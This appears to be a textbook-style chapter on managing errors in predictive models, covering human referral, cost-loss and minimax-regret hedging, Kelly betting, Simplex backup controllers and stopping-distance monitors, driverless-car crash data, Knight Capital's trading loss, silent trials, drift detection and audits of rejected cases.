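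Having no radiologist read low-risk scans would save more work but lead to more missed cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 past Norwegian examinations, which estimated that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 16 missed cancers per 100,000 women. Whether the time saved justifies these misses depends partly on how the radiologists would use it.

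### Reviewers who see only hard cases

In the Swedish trial, radiologists still read ordinary scans as well as suspicious ones. Under full abstention, reviewers see only cases in which the model is uncertain, which may well be difficult for them too. If so, an organization that sets $d$ from its reviewers' average accuracy will refer too many cases. Suppose the reviewer above is wrong in 6% of all cases but in 20% of referred ones. The true referral cost is then 0.24 instead of 0.10, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.76. In the example with 1,000 cases, the model should now keep the 100 cases in which its confidence is 80%.

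Hard cases also take longer, so a 70% cut in cases saves less than 70% of the time. Reviewers who never see ordinary cases may lose their sense of what is normal, and new staff may never acquire it. Mixing some ordinary cases into the queue would help both groups but reduce the time saved.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer of referred scans, who sees a higher share of real problems, may therefore be more alert than one who reads thousands of normal scans, but is probably also quicker to raise a false alarm.

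Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they are shown. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested referral on wildlife conservation images in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. People were more accurate when they were told that the AI had referred the case but were not shown its prediction. A plausible explanation is that referred predictions are by definition among the model's least reliable, and automation bias may lead people to accept them anyway.

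Referrals can also exceed what the staff can handle. Suppose an office has 1,000 cases a day and refers 100 of them to staff who can handle 120. If a new application form makes the model uncertain about 300 a day, the backlog grows by 180 a day and reaches 900 after five working days. If the office lowers the threshold to reduce referrals, it will release the model's least reliable answers just when the cases have changed. The office needs a plan for such an increase before it starts using the model, such as extra staff or a default that does little harm.

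### Decisions that cannot wait

Referral takes at least as long as a person needs to notice the case, understand it and respond. The fatal crash of Uber's test car in Arizona shows what can happen when there isn't enough time. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, Uber had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency. The delay was meant to prevent unnecessary braking by giving the system time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. At about 40 mph, the car travelled about 18 m in that second. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

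When there is no time to refer an uncertain case to a person, the system needs a default action, which designers have to choose in advance. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention self-driving cars that switch to a backup system or hand control to the driver when confidence drops. Handing over control is still a referral, so it fails if the driver can't respond in time. Stopping is often a better default, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. An insulin system that loses its glucose sensor can return to a preset insulin rate, which is safer than guessing the missing reading but still wrong for someone whose glucose is already falling.

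## Hedged decisions

A hedged decision is an action chosen to limit the loss if the prediction behind it is wrong. Examples include using a safe default and buying fire insurance, which few buyers expect to need. Whether such protection is worthwhile depends on what must be given up for it, how large a loss it prevents and how likely that loss is.

### The cost–loss rule

Take a warehouse owner reading a flood forecast. Moving the stock upstairs costs €10,000, and a flood would destroy stock worth €200,000. Call the cost of protection $C$, the loss $L$ and the probability of a flood $p$, and assume that protection prevents the whole loss. The expected cost is $C$ with protection and $pL$ without it, so protection is cheaper on average when

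$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The threshold for the warehouse is 5%. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson apply the rule to a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss and is therefore worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to work by Ångström in 1922.

Two people can read the same forecast and rightly act differently. At a 20% chance of flooding, the warehouse owner should move the stock, while a farmer whose precautions would cost half the possible loss should do nothing. Forecasters therefore help more people by publishing the probability than by announcing "flood" or "no flood".

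The threshold rises if protection works only partly. If moving the stock saves 60% of its value, the owner should move it when the probability of a flood exceeds $C/(0.6L)$, or about 8.3%. The threshold falls if the loss would ruin the owner, because an owner bankrupted by the first flood cannot average the loss over later ones.

### When the probability is uncertain too

Suppose the forecast is 3%, but the river has changed since forecasters built their model, so the true probability could be anything from 3% to 10%. An owner who trusts the 3% leaves the stock where it is. The owner can instead compare the regret of each action, as with the hospital's new sepsis alert. An action's regret is its extra expected cost over the best action for the true probability.

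| | True probability 3% | True probability 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of protecting | €10,000 | €10,000 | |
| Expected cost of not protecting | €6,000 | €20,000 | |
| Regret of protecting | €4,000 | €0 | €4,000 |
| Regret of not protecting | €0 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

The minimax-regret rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest, so the owner should protect. For a probability between $a$ and $b$, this means protecting when $bL - C$ exceeds $C - aL$, which simplifies to

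$$\frac{a+b}{2} > \frac{C}{L}$$

The midpoint here is 6.5%, comfortably above 5%.

A more cautious owner could use the worst-case rule and choose the action whose highest possible expected cost is lowest. Protecting costs €10,000, while not protecting has an expected cost of up to €20,000, so this owner also protects. Only the top of the probability range matters under this rule. An owner willing to weight the possible probabilities can instead apply the cost–loss rule to their weighted average. With equal weight on every value from 3% to 10%, the average is 6.5%, and all three methods lead to protecting.

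The three rules stop agreeing when the weights or the range change. If the owner puts 80% of the weight on 3% and the rest on 10%, the average is 4.4%, so averaging favours leaving the stock alone, while the other two rules still favour moving it. If the range is 1% to 7%, only the worst-case rule favours moving the stock. The largest regret is then €8,000 for moving it and €4,000 for leaving it alone, and the equal-weight average is 4%.

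Averaging is the best method when the weights are based on evidence, because it gives the lowest expected loss. The worst-case rule makes most sense when the worst outcome would be ruinous. Minimax regret suits an owner who has no basis for the weights and doesn't want to ignore either kind of mistake.

The regrets in the table compare expected costs. Comparing final outcomes instead gives a regret of €10,000 for protecting when no flood comes and €190,000 for not protecting when one does. Neither figure depends on the probability of a flood, so an owner who used them would move the stock however unlikely the flood was.

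### Safety margins in learning

A developer choosing a model for unknown conditions has a similar problem. Varshney and Alemzadeh use $\theta$ for whatever is uncertain about those conditions, such as how common a disease will be. $R(h,\theta)$ is the expected loss of model $h$ under them, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the expected loss of the best model for someone who knew $\theta$. Their version of an engineer's safety margin is to choose the $h$ that minimizes

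$$\max_\theta \left[R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\right]$$

This is minimax regret applied to models. They also allow the ratio $R(h,\theta)/R^*(\theta)$, which corresponds to a safety factor. The difference and the ratio can rank the same errors differently. An error rate of 0.5% where 0.1% was possible is five times the achievable rate but only 0.4 percentage points above it, while 30% where 20% was possible is 1.5 times the achievable rate and 10 points above it.

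Distributionally robust optimization applies the worst-case rule instead. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as choosing the decision $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x, Z)]$$

where $Z$ is the unknown quantity, $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set, a collection of probability distributions that fit what the decision-maker knows.

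The approach began with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newspaper seller who knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of daily demand. If each paper costs $c$ and sells for $s$, and unsold copies are worthless, the best order for the worst distribution is usually

$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{s-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{s-c}}\right)$$

With an average demand of 100, a standard deviation of 30, a cost of €0.20 and a price of €1, the seller orders about 123 papers and makes at least €68 a day on average, whatever the shape of the distribution. If demand follows a bell curve, the ideal order is 125, and hedging by ordering 123 instead loses the seller less than 5 cents a day on average.

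Hedging can make decisions too cautious if the ambiguity set is too large. Kuhn and colleagues note that sets like Scarf's always include some implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Newer methods include only distributions within a chosen distance of the past data. The user can shrink that distance as data accumulate, until the method just minimizes the average loss. This approach works against chance errors in a sample, but less well against distribution shift.

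Guarding against the largest loss can also lead a developer to focus on errors that no model could avoid. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts a number. Under the first condition the number is always 0.1, and under the second it is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The developer chooses between always predicting 0.3 and always predicting 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

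| Prediction | Expected loss, first condition | Expected loss, second condition | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule favours 0.6, although 0.3 is much better under the first condition and hardly worse under the second. Even a perfect estimate of the average would have a loss of 0.25 under the second condition, because the outcome is a coin flip. Minimax regret favours 0.3 because it subtracts the best achievable loss, which removes most of this noise.

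Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimax regret does worse than the worst-case rule. With one of their numbers filled in, model A has losses of 0 and 1 under two conditions, model B has 0.5 and 0.9, and model C has 0.51 and 0.4. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects B. The worst-case rule selects C, whose loss is only 0.01 higher than B's under the first condition and 0.5 lower under the second.

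The odd result depends on model A, which neither rule selects. Without A, the largest regret is 0.5 for B and 0.01 for C, so minimax regret selects C as well. A developer should therefore look at the whole table of losses and check whether removing a poor option changes the choice.

### Robust decision making

Some decisions involve so many unknowns that nobody can write down a credible ambiguity set. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, developed robust decision making for these cases. Lempert (2021) describes it as proposing a plan, stress-testing it and revising it to make it more robust. The usual approach is to predict the future and then find the best plan for it.

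The Inland Empire Utilities Agency manages water in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In its 2005 plan, the agency relied on more groundwater and recycled water and assumed that the climate would not change. Projections from 21 climate models suggested that by 2030 winter rain and snow could increase by about 10% but would more likely fall, by up to 20%.

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers simulated the plan to 2040 in 200 scenarios with declining precipitation. The scenarios also varied in urban development, groundwater, the price of imported water and how soon the agency would complete its projects. They deemed unacceptable any total cost above $3.75 billion, including the cost of shortages.

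| Plan | Scenarios costing over $3.75 billion, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Existing plan, never changed | Nearly 120 |
| Existing plan, with more measures if reserves run low | About 30 |
| All the extra measures at once | Almost none |

A statistical search of the results showed that the existing plan was likely to fail when precipitation fell sharply, climate change cut imports heavily, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin, all at the same time. Knowing these conditions is more useful to a planner than a single forecast, because the agency can watch for them.

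Under the second plan, the agency monitors the gap between available supply and demand. If the gap's five-year average falls below a threshold, the agency captures more storm water and promotes more efficient use. This adds slow feedback control to an open-loop plan, and it can work only if the new measures take effect before the shortage begins. *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010), a paper on the same case, reports that such updating eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. Updating combined with expanding a groundwater bank and recycling sooner eliminated more than 80%.

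These results come from simulations of the region. The case is also unusually favourable to early action because the agency expected many local measures to be cheaper than imported water, which would offset part of the hedge's cost. Even so, RAND points out that doing everything at once could take too much staff time and political goodwill.

### Small, reversible and divided steps

Most organizations will never run hundreds of simulations, but they can often make the first step smaller. Consider a new procedure for 1,000 cases that gains €100 a case if it works and loses €300 a case if it doesn't, with a 60% chance of working. Applying it to every case at once has an expected loss of €60,000. Trying it on 50 cases and extending it only if it works has an expected gain of €54,000:

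$$0.6 \times 1{,}000 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 50 \times 300 = 54{,}000$$

The small trial turns a bad gamble into a good one if its result is clear and arrives before the organization has to commit the rest of its resources. Zillow did not meet that condition, because it kept buying homes faster than it learned what they would sell for.

A reversible action can be worth a higher price for the same reason. A flood wall might cost €1 million, while hiring temporary barriers for a year costs €150,000. If a survey due next year has an even chance of showing that the wall is unnecessary, hiring barriers first has an expected cost of €650,000. This assumes that the barriers protect as well as the wall during that year and that the price of the wall doesn't rise.

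A decision-maker can also split a commitment between options. If the warehouse owner can move part of the stock for a proportionate share of the cost, moving five-sevenths of it reduces the largest regret from €4,000 to about €2,860, and the regret is the same whether the true probability is 3% or 10%. Spreading money or goods over several places works in a similar way, but only if those places are unlikely to fail together, so using two warehouses on the same flood plain would help little.

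### Betting less than the estimate suggests

Limiting the size of an action can be a hedge even when its direction is right. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out what share of their money gamblers should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, with probability $p$ of winning, *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) gives the share as $2p - 1$. At $p = 0.57$, gamblers should stake 14% of their money.

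If the stake is a share $f$ of the gambler's money, the long-run growth per bet is

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

The table shows what happens if the gambler believes the chance is 57% but it is really 53%.

| Stake | Growth per bet if the chance is 57% | Growth per bet if the chance is 53% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (full Kelly) | +0.98% | −0.14% |
| 7% (half Kelly) | +0.74% | +0.18% |

Halving the stake gives up a quarter of the growth if the estimate is right. If the estimate is wrong and the true chance of winning is 53%, a typical gambler who stakes 14% of their money on each bet has about 36% of the original amount left after 700 bets, while one who stakes 7% has about 3.4 times the original amount.

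Smaller bets also reduce the damage from bad luck when the estimate is right. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 favourable bets, each starting with 1,000 units of money. With full Kelly stakes, 8.4% of the runs lost at least half the money, compared with 1% for half Kelly. Half Kelly also had a lower median result, 8,043 instead of 17,269. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule is best only for people with one particular attitude to risk, and that it can lose heavily however long the run. Ziemba accepts both points, and one of the simulated full Kelly runs ended with 18 units.

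The error in an estimate also tends to go in the harmful direction. Someone who picks the most attractive of many options is likely to pick one whose estimate is too high, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. *Optimal Betting* (2025) warns that such errors can lead to over-betting and ruin, and cites work showing that a fractional stake is equivalent to a full stake based on more cautious estimates. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the best fraction of the estimated Kelly stake, under its assumptions, as

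$$f^* = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $s^2$ measures the strength of the real advantage and $\tau^2$ the estimation error in the same units. If the two are equal, half Kelly is best and a full stake produces no growth at all. The difficulty in practice is that someone who knew $s^2$ accurately would hardly need the correction, so half is a sensible rule of thumb more than a measured optimum.

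### What hedging costs

Hedging costs money every time, though the feared event usually does not happen. If the true chance of a flood is 3%, a warehouse owner who protects on 100 occasions spends €1 million to avoid an expected €600,000 of losses. The owner can justify the extra €400,000 as protection against a 10% chance, at which the same precautions would have avoided an expected €2 million of losses. The owner also doesn't have to keep paying it indefinitely, because after 100 such forecasts a record of about 3 floods looks quite different from a record of about 10.

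That reply holds only if people can still see the outcome after taking the precaution. An owner who moves stock to avoid a flood can still see whether the flood comes. But a court that detains every defendant it is unsure about never sees what they would have done if released, so it can continue the hedge for decades without anyone discovering that it was unnecessary.

People may also stop taking precautions if they are asked to too often. Roulston and Smith (2004) adapted the cost–loss rule for warnings that fewer people obey after false alarms, and found that the best threshold can then be higher than $C/L$. Suppose a season has 20 days with a 50% chance of a flood and 100 days with a 6% chance. Warning on all 120 days would cover 16 expected floods, but if only 40% of people still respond, it would prevent damage equivalent to 6.4 floods. Warning only on the 20 riskiest days would cover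 10 expected floods and, if 90% of people respond, prevent damage equivalent to 9, with far fewer days of disruption.

Another objection is that the analyst can influence the answer by choosing the range of possibilities. Under minimax regret, the warehouse owner protects if the range is 3% to 10% but not if it is 1% to 7%. RAND's later *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* tested a regional water plan in 2,424 futures that assumed a major water project would be completed, and 565 of them, or 23%, led to serious shortages by 2035. A quarter of the 2,424 futures assumed high population growth, and 58% of those led to serious shortages. Leaving them out would have cut the overall failure rate to about 12%.

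The 23% is therefore not the probability of a shortage, and neither is the 120 out of 200 in the earlier study, which left out wetter futures. Robust decision making is more useful for finding the conditions under which a plan fails than for counting failures. Those conditions are also easier to check, since an outsider can dispute whether high growth is plausible without rerunning the simulations. In a simple decision, the owner can likewise publish the 5% threshold and let others argue about whether the flood risk is above or below it. Averaging over a prior doesn't avoid the objection, because someone still has to choose the weights.

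The hardest objection to answer is that one party's caution can harm another. Suppose a dam operator can release water early to prevent a possible €200,000 loss. The release costs the operator €10,000 in lost electricity and floods €15,000 worth of crops downstream. If the operator counts only its own costs, the threshold for releasing water is a 5% probability of the loss. When that probability is known only to lie between 3% and 10%, minimax regret favours a release. Including the farmers' losses raises the cost to €25,000 and the threshold to 12.5%. All three rules then favour keeping the water back, because that is better at every probability in the range.

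The remedy is to count everyone's losses before choosing a rule, and to make the party that benefits from the caution compensate those it harms. Compensation works for lost crops, but much less well for a person whom a court has jailed as a precaution. For predictions about people, Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest capping the expected harm to a protected group at, for example, 5/4 of the expected harm to others. A developer could meet that cap by making outcomes worse for the others, so the total harm needs a limit too.

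## Fixed limits, backup controllers and monitoring

Unlike referral, a fixed limit doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and unlike most hedges, it doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely a loss is. If an insulin pump can deliver at most 2 units an hour, even a confident but wrong prediction can't make it deliver 10. But a single number is often too crude. A speed of 20 m/s is safe on an empty road but dangerous 15 m behind a stopped lorry. Engineers therefore also set limits that vary with the state of the machine, and add a backup controller that takes over at the limit.

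### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential arrangement of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) explains that it combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. A complex controller, which can be a neural network or anything else that engineers cannot fully verify, normally runs the machine. A simple backup controller, which they have verified, performs less well but keeps the machine safe. A monitor checks the machine's state and switches to the backup when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

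The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a wall 5 m ahead is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time. The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how much the state can change before the next check.

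If the monitor, the backup and the assumptions behind them are sound, the machine stays safe whatever the complex controller does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) allows the complex controller to be a human pilot, and gives the roll and pull-up of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system as an example of a backup controller.

### A monitor for stopping distance

Suppose the backup controller in a car does nothing except brake hard. To stop before an obstacle, the car needs a gap of at least its reaction distance plus its braking distance:

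$$d_{\min} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the time between the switch and full braking, and $a$ is the deceleration the backup can rely on. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 10 m plus 33.3 m, or 43.3 m, to stop.

If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 m between checks. It could also gain 0.3 m/s if the complex controller is accelerating at 3 m/s², and it needs 44.5 m to stop from 20.3 m/s. The monitor should therefore switch whenever the gap is below about 46.5 m.

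This calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. The table shows what happens when one input is wrong, for a car travelling at 20 m/s whose monitor switches at a calculated gap of 46.5 m.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops about 3 m short of the obstacle |
| Distance sensor reads 20% too far | Hits it at 7.4 m/s |
| Wet road allows only 3 m/s² | Hits it at 13.5 m/s |
| Sensor misses the obstacle | Hits it at 20 m/s |

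An anti-lock brake works without an advance estimate of the road's friction, but this monitor needs one to predict whether the backup will succeed. A cautious designer could assume a deceleration of 3 m/s² everywhere, but the car would then need a gap of at least 77 m even on a dry road. The monitor also needs its own way of detecting obstacles. If it uses the same camera software as the complex controller, both will miss any obstacle that the software misses. Comparing independent sensors helps here for the same reason as in the revised 737 MAX.

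The formula treats the obstacle as stationary, but another car may pull out. The system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* handles this by calculating every position each vehicle could reach in the near future. It switches to the backup when the car's own reachable positions overlap with another vehicle's or with an obstacle.

Some designs intervene less drastically. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts switching with shielding, which rejects or changes individual unsafe actions and leaves the complex controller in charge. A shield could block acceleration at 50 m and still let the car steer. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design stays in control permanently once the monitor switches to it. Their version can return control to the complex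 controller. In the car, returning control at 46.6 m could make the two controllers alternate several times a second, so the designer might wait until the gap reaches 60 m.

A good backup controller can also be too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks made while the system runs can replace that verification. A car, for example, would carry out a command only if it could still follow a complete, checked plan for stopping afterwards. Otherwise, it would follow the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, simulated F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

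### Automated driving

A driverless car detects other road users with learned models and follows its planned path by feedback control. The feedback corrects for a headwind or a worn tyre, but not for a pedestrian the models missed. New images can correct a brief mistake, but not one the models repeat in every image.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows that such a mistake can also make a precaution dangerous. A driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over and dragged her about 6 m. Pulling over is a sensible default after many minor collisions, but here it depended on the same faulty perception.

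The best recent independent evidence on how often driverless cars crash comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, studies Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough mileage. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. The study compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways.

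| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
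| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Overall, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but about 3% higher in Austin, where there were only two crashes. The cyclist figure is too uncertain to show whether Waymo does better or worse than human drivers.

Operators had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This judgment is subjective, but even if the correct Waymo count were twice theirs, the rate would be 37% below the human one. It is a harder problem that they could not match the human and Waymo driving by street or time of day. The human baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person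 can.

The injury comparison favours Waymo partly because 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all US operators, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Teoh and colleagues recorded no Waymo deaths, but this is weak evidence of a lower fatality rate because even human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles.

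According to newer figures on Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. These reductions depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and adjusts for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which is reasonable but requires more modelling. Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.67 in San Francisco, about half the lower human figure.

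Newer human-driven cars are also a fairer benchmark for self-driving cars than the average car is. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with the latest generation of human-driven cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

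Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's whole system crashes less often than people do in the places studied. They don't show how much of the difference comes from perception, motion control or the company's choice of roads, and they don't apply to other operators. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

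### Cooling a data centre

Google's data centres are a lower-risk place to use a learned controller, because temperatures are easy to measure and a poor choice usually only wastes electricity. In 2016 Google and its subsidiary DeepMind introduced a model that recommended settings for fans and other cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, which cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

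By 2018 the model was controlling the equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of many possible actions and chose the cheapest that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions about which it had low confidence, but most of the other safeguards worked without that estimate:

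- The model checked each action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked it again against its own.
- If the system broke a constraint, it automatically returned to a neutral state, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes.
- Operators could switch the model off at any time, and conventional rules would take over.

The operators also kept the model within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. The reported improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These are the companies' own figures, measured against past performance, so other changes may explain part of the gain.

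Later results elsewhere were smaller. In 2022 Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and the cooling company Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests at two commercial sites. Meta reported in 2024 that in a pilot, a controller trained in simulation had cut supply fans' energy use by 20%.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

Knight Capital, a US broker, had a limit but had not connected it to anything that could stop its trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the regulator, the SEC, describes how Knight installed new trading code in late July 2012. A technician missed one of eight servers, so that server still held an old function that no longer tracked how many shares it had traded. On 1 August, orders meant for the new code activated the old function. While processing 212 customer orders, the function bought and sold 397 million shares in about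 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate at which these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in under a second, too quickly for anyone to enforce it.

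Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

An automatic stop could have worked without identifying the fault, either by comparing the orders leaving the system with those coming in or by blocking new orders once Knight's total exposure passed a threshold. Stopping is a good backup for a broker because it can usually stop sending orders without much harm, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep it flying. Knight paid a further $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

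### Silent trials and staged release

An automatic stop relies on a quantity the system can measure immediately, such as money at risk. A welfare office can cap the number of investigations in the same way, but it still won't know from the cap which scores are wrong. When results take months to arrive, the operator has to check for errors before releasing the system and keep checking afterwards.

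In a silent trial, the model scores real cases as they arrive, but the people deciding those cases don't see the scores. This can reveal faults that a test on old records misses. For example, a laboratory result may reach the live system hours later than the old records suggest, or the model may raise more alarms than the staff can handle. The trial also shows how patients fare without the model's influence.

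A silent trial has to run until it includes enough cases to measure the model's miss rate. If 7% of hospital patients develop sepsis, 1,000 hospitalizations provide about 70 cases. If the model misses 24% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a true miss rate of 60% but too large to tell 20% from 28%. A silent trial also can't show how staff will respond to the alarms, or what would have happened to people whom the usual decision excluded.

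Staged release limits how many people an undetected error can affect. The welfare office would score 6,000 people before it saw its first results. If it starts with a random 5%, it scores only 300 in that time and can compare them with the people it handled the old way. Each stage also has to produce evidence of how the system performs. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time, but the trading programme that would use the code did not begin until 1 August, so Knight could not see during those stages how the code would handle the programme's orders.

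### Drift when outcomes arrive late

After release, an operator can check immediately whether the cases have changed. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each band of a variable during training, $q_i$, with the share now, $p_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose 30%, 50% and 20% of applicants had low, middle and high incomes in the training data, and the shares are now 20%, 45% and 35%. The population stability index is 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 should be investigated and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift. But a shift in the mix of applicants doesn't always make the predictions worse, and they can fail without one, as when retention contracts expire.

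Only outcomes show whether the error rate has risen. Suppose an office learns the results of 100 cases a month, of which 10 are normally wrong, and the true rate rises to 15%. An alarm that sounds at 20 errors in one month would take about nine months on average to go off. A cumulative sum detects small, lasting changes sooner by carrying the excess forward:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 12.5)$$

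Here $x_t$ is the number of errors in month $t$. If the alarm is set to sound when $S_t$ passes 10, it takes about five months to sound, with fewer false alarms. If each result also takes six months to arrive, the office still waits nearly a year for the alarm. Better statistics can't shorten the wait for results, so a slow system needs a small first stage or a less harmful action.

### Random audits of rejected cases

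Monitoring covers only the cases whose outcomes are observed. When the decisions themselves determine which outcomes are observed, a problem called selective labels, the remedy is to choose some of the other cases at random and find out their outcomes too.

Suppose a fraud model clears 9,000 people, and the office checks 300 of them at random and finds 6 cases of fraud. Each person checked represents 30 of those cleared, so the model probably missed about 180 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 390, which is wide but far better than no estimate. The auditors shouldn't see the model's scores, because automation bias could lead them to confirm what it predicted.

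Audits burden people the model would have left alone, so a request for one payslip is much easier to justify than a full investigation. A lender can approve small loans to a random 2% of rejected applicants and accept the extra defaults in order to learn whether such applicants repay. Bail decisions are harder to randomize because a court can't release people it considers very dangerous just to test the model. It can randomize among defendants near the threshold, where either decision is defensible.

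### Appeals and repair

Appeals reveal errors that audits may miss, because the person affected often knows facts that the records lack. But people who benefit from an error have no reason to appeal, and many of those harmed by one don't know how to appeal or can't find the evidence. Robodebt relied on recipients to disprove their debts, some of which were several years old. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system is accurate. When an action does serious harm, the office should also suspend it until someone who can consider more than the score has decided the appeal.

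A successful appeal may expose a fault that affects many other people. Suppose one faulty rule makes 500 decisions wrong, and 5% of those affected appeal. Correcting only the 25 decisions under appeal leaves 475 people with the same error. The office can find them by running old cases through the corrected rule, but only if it stored each decision's inputs, score and model version. It should then repay them without waiting for them to apply, since many will not know that the decision was wrong.
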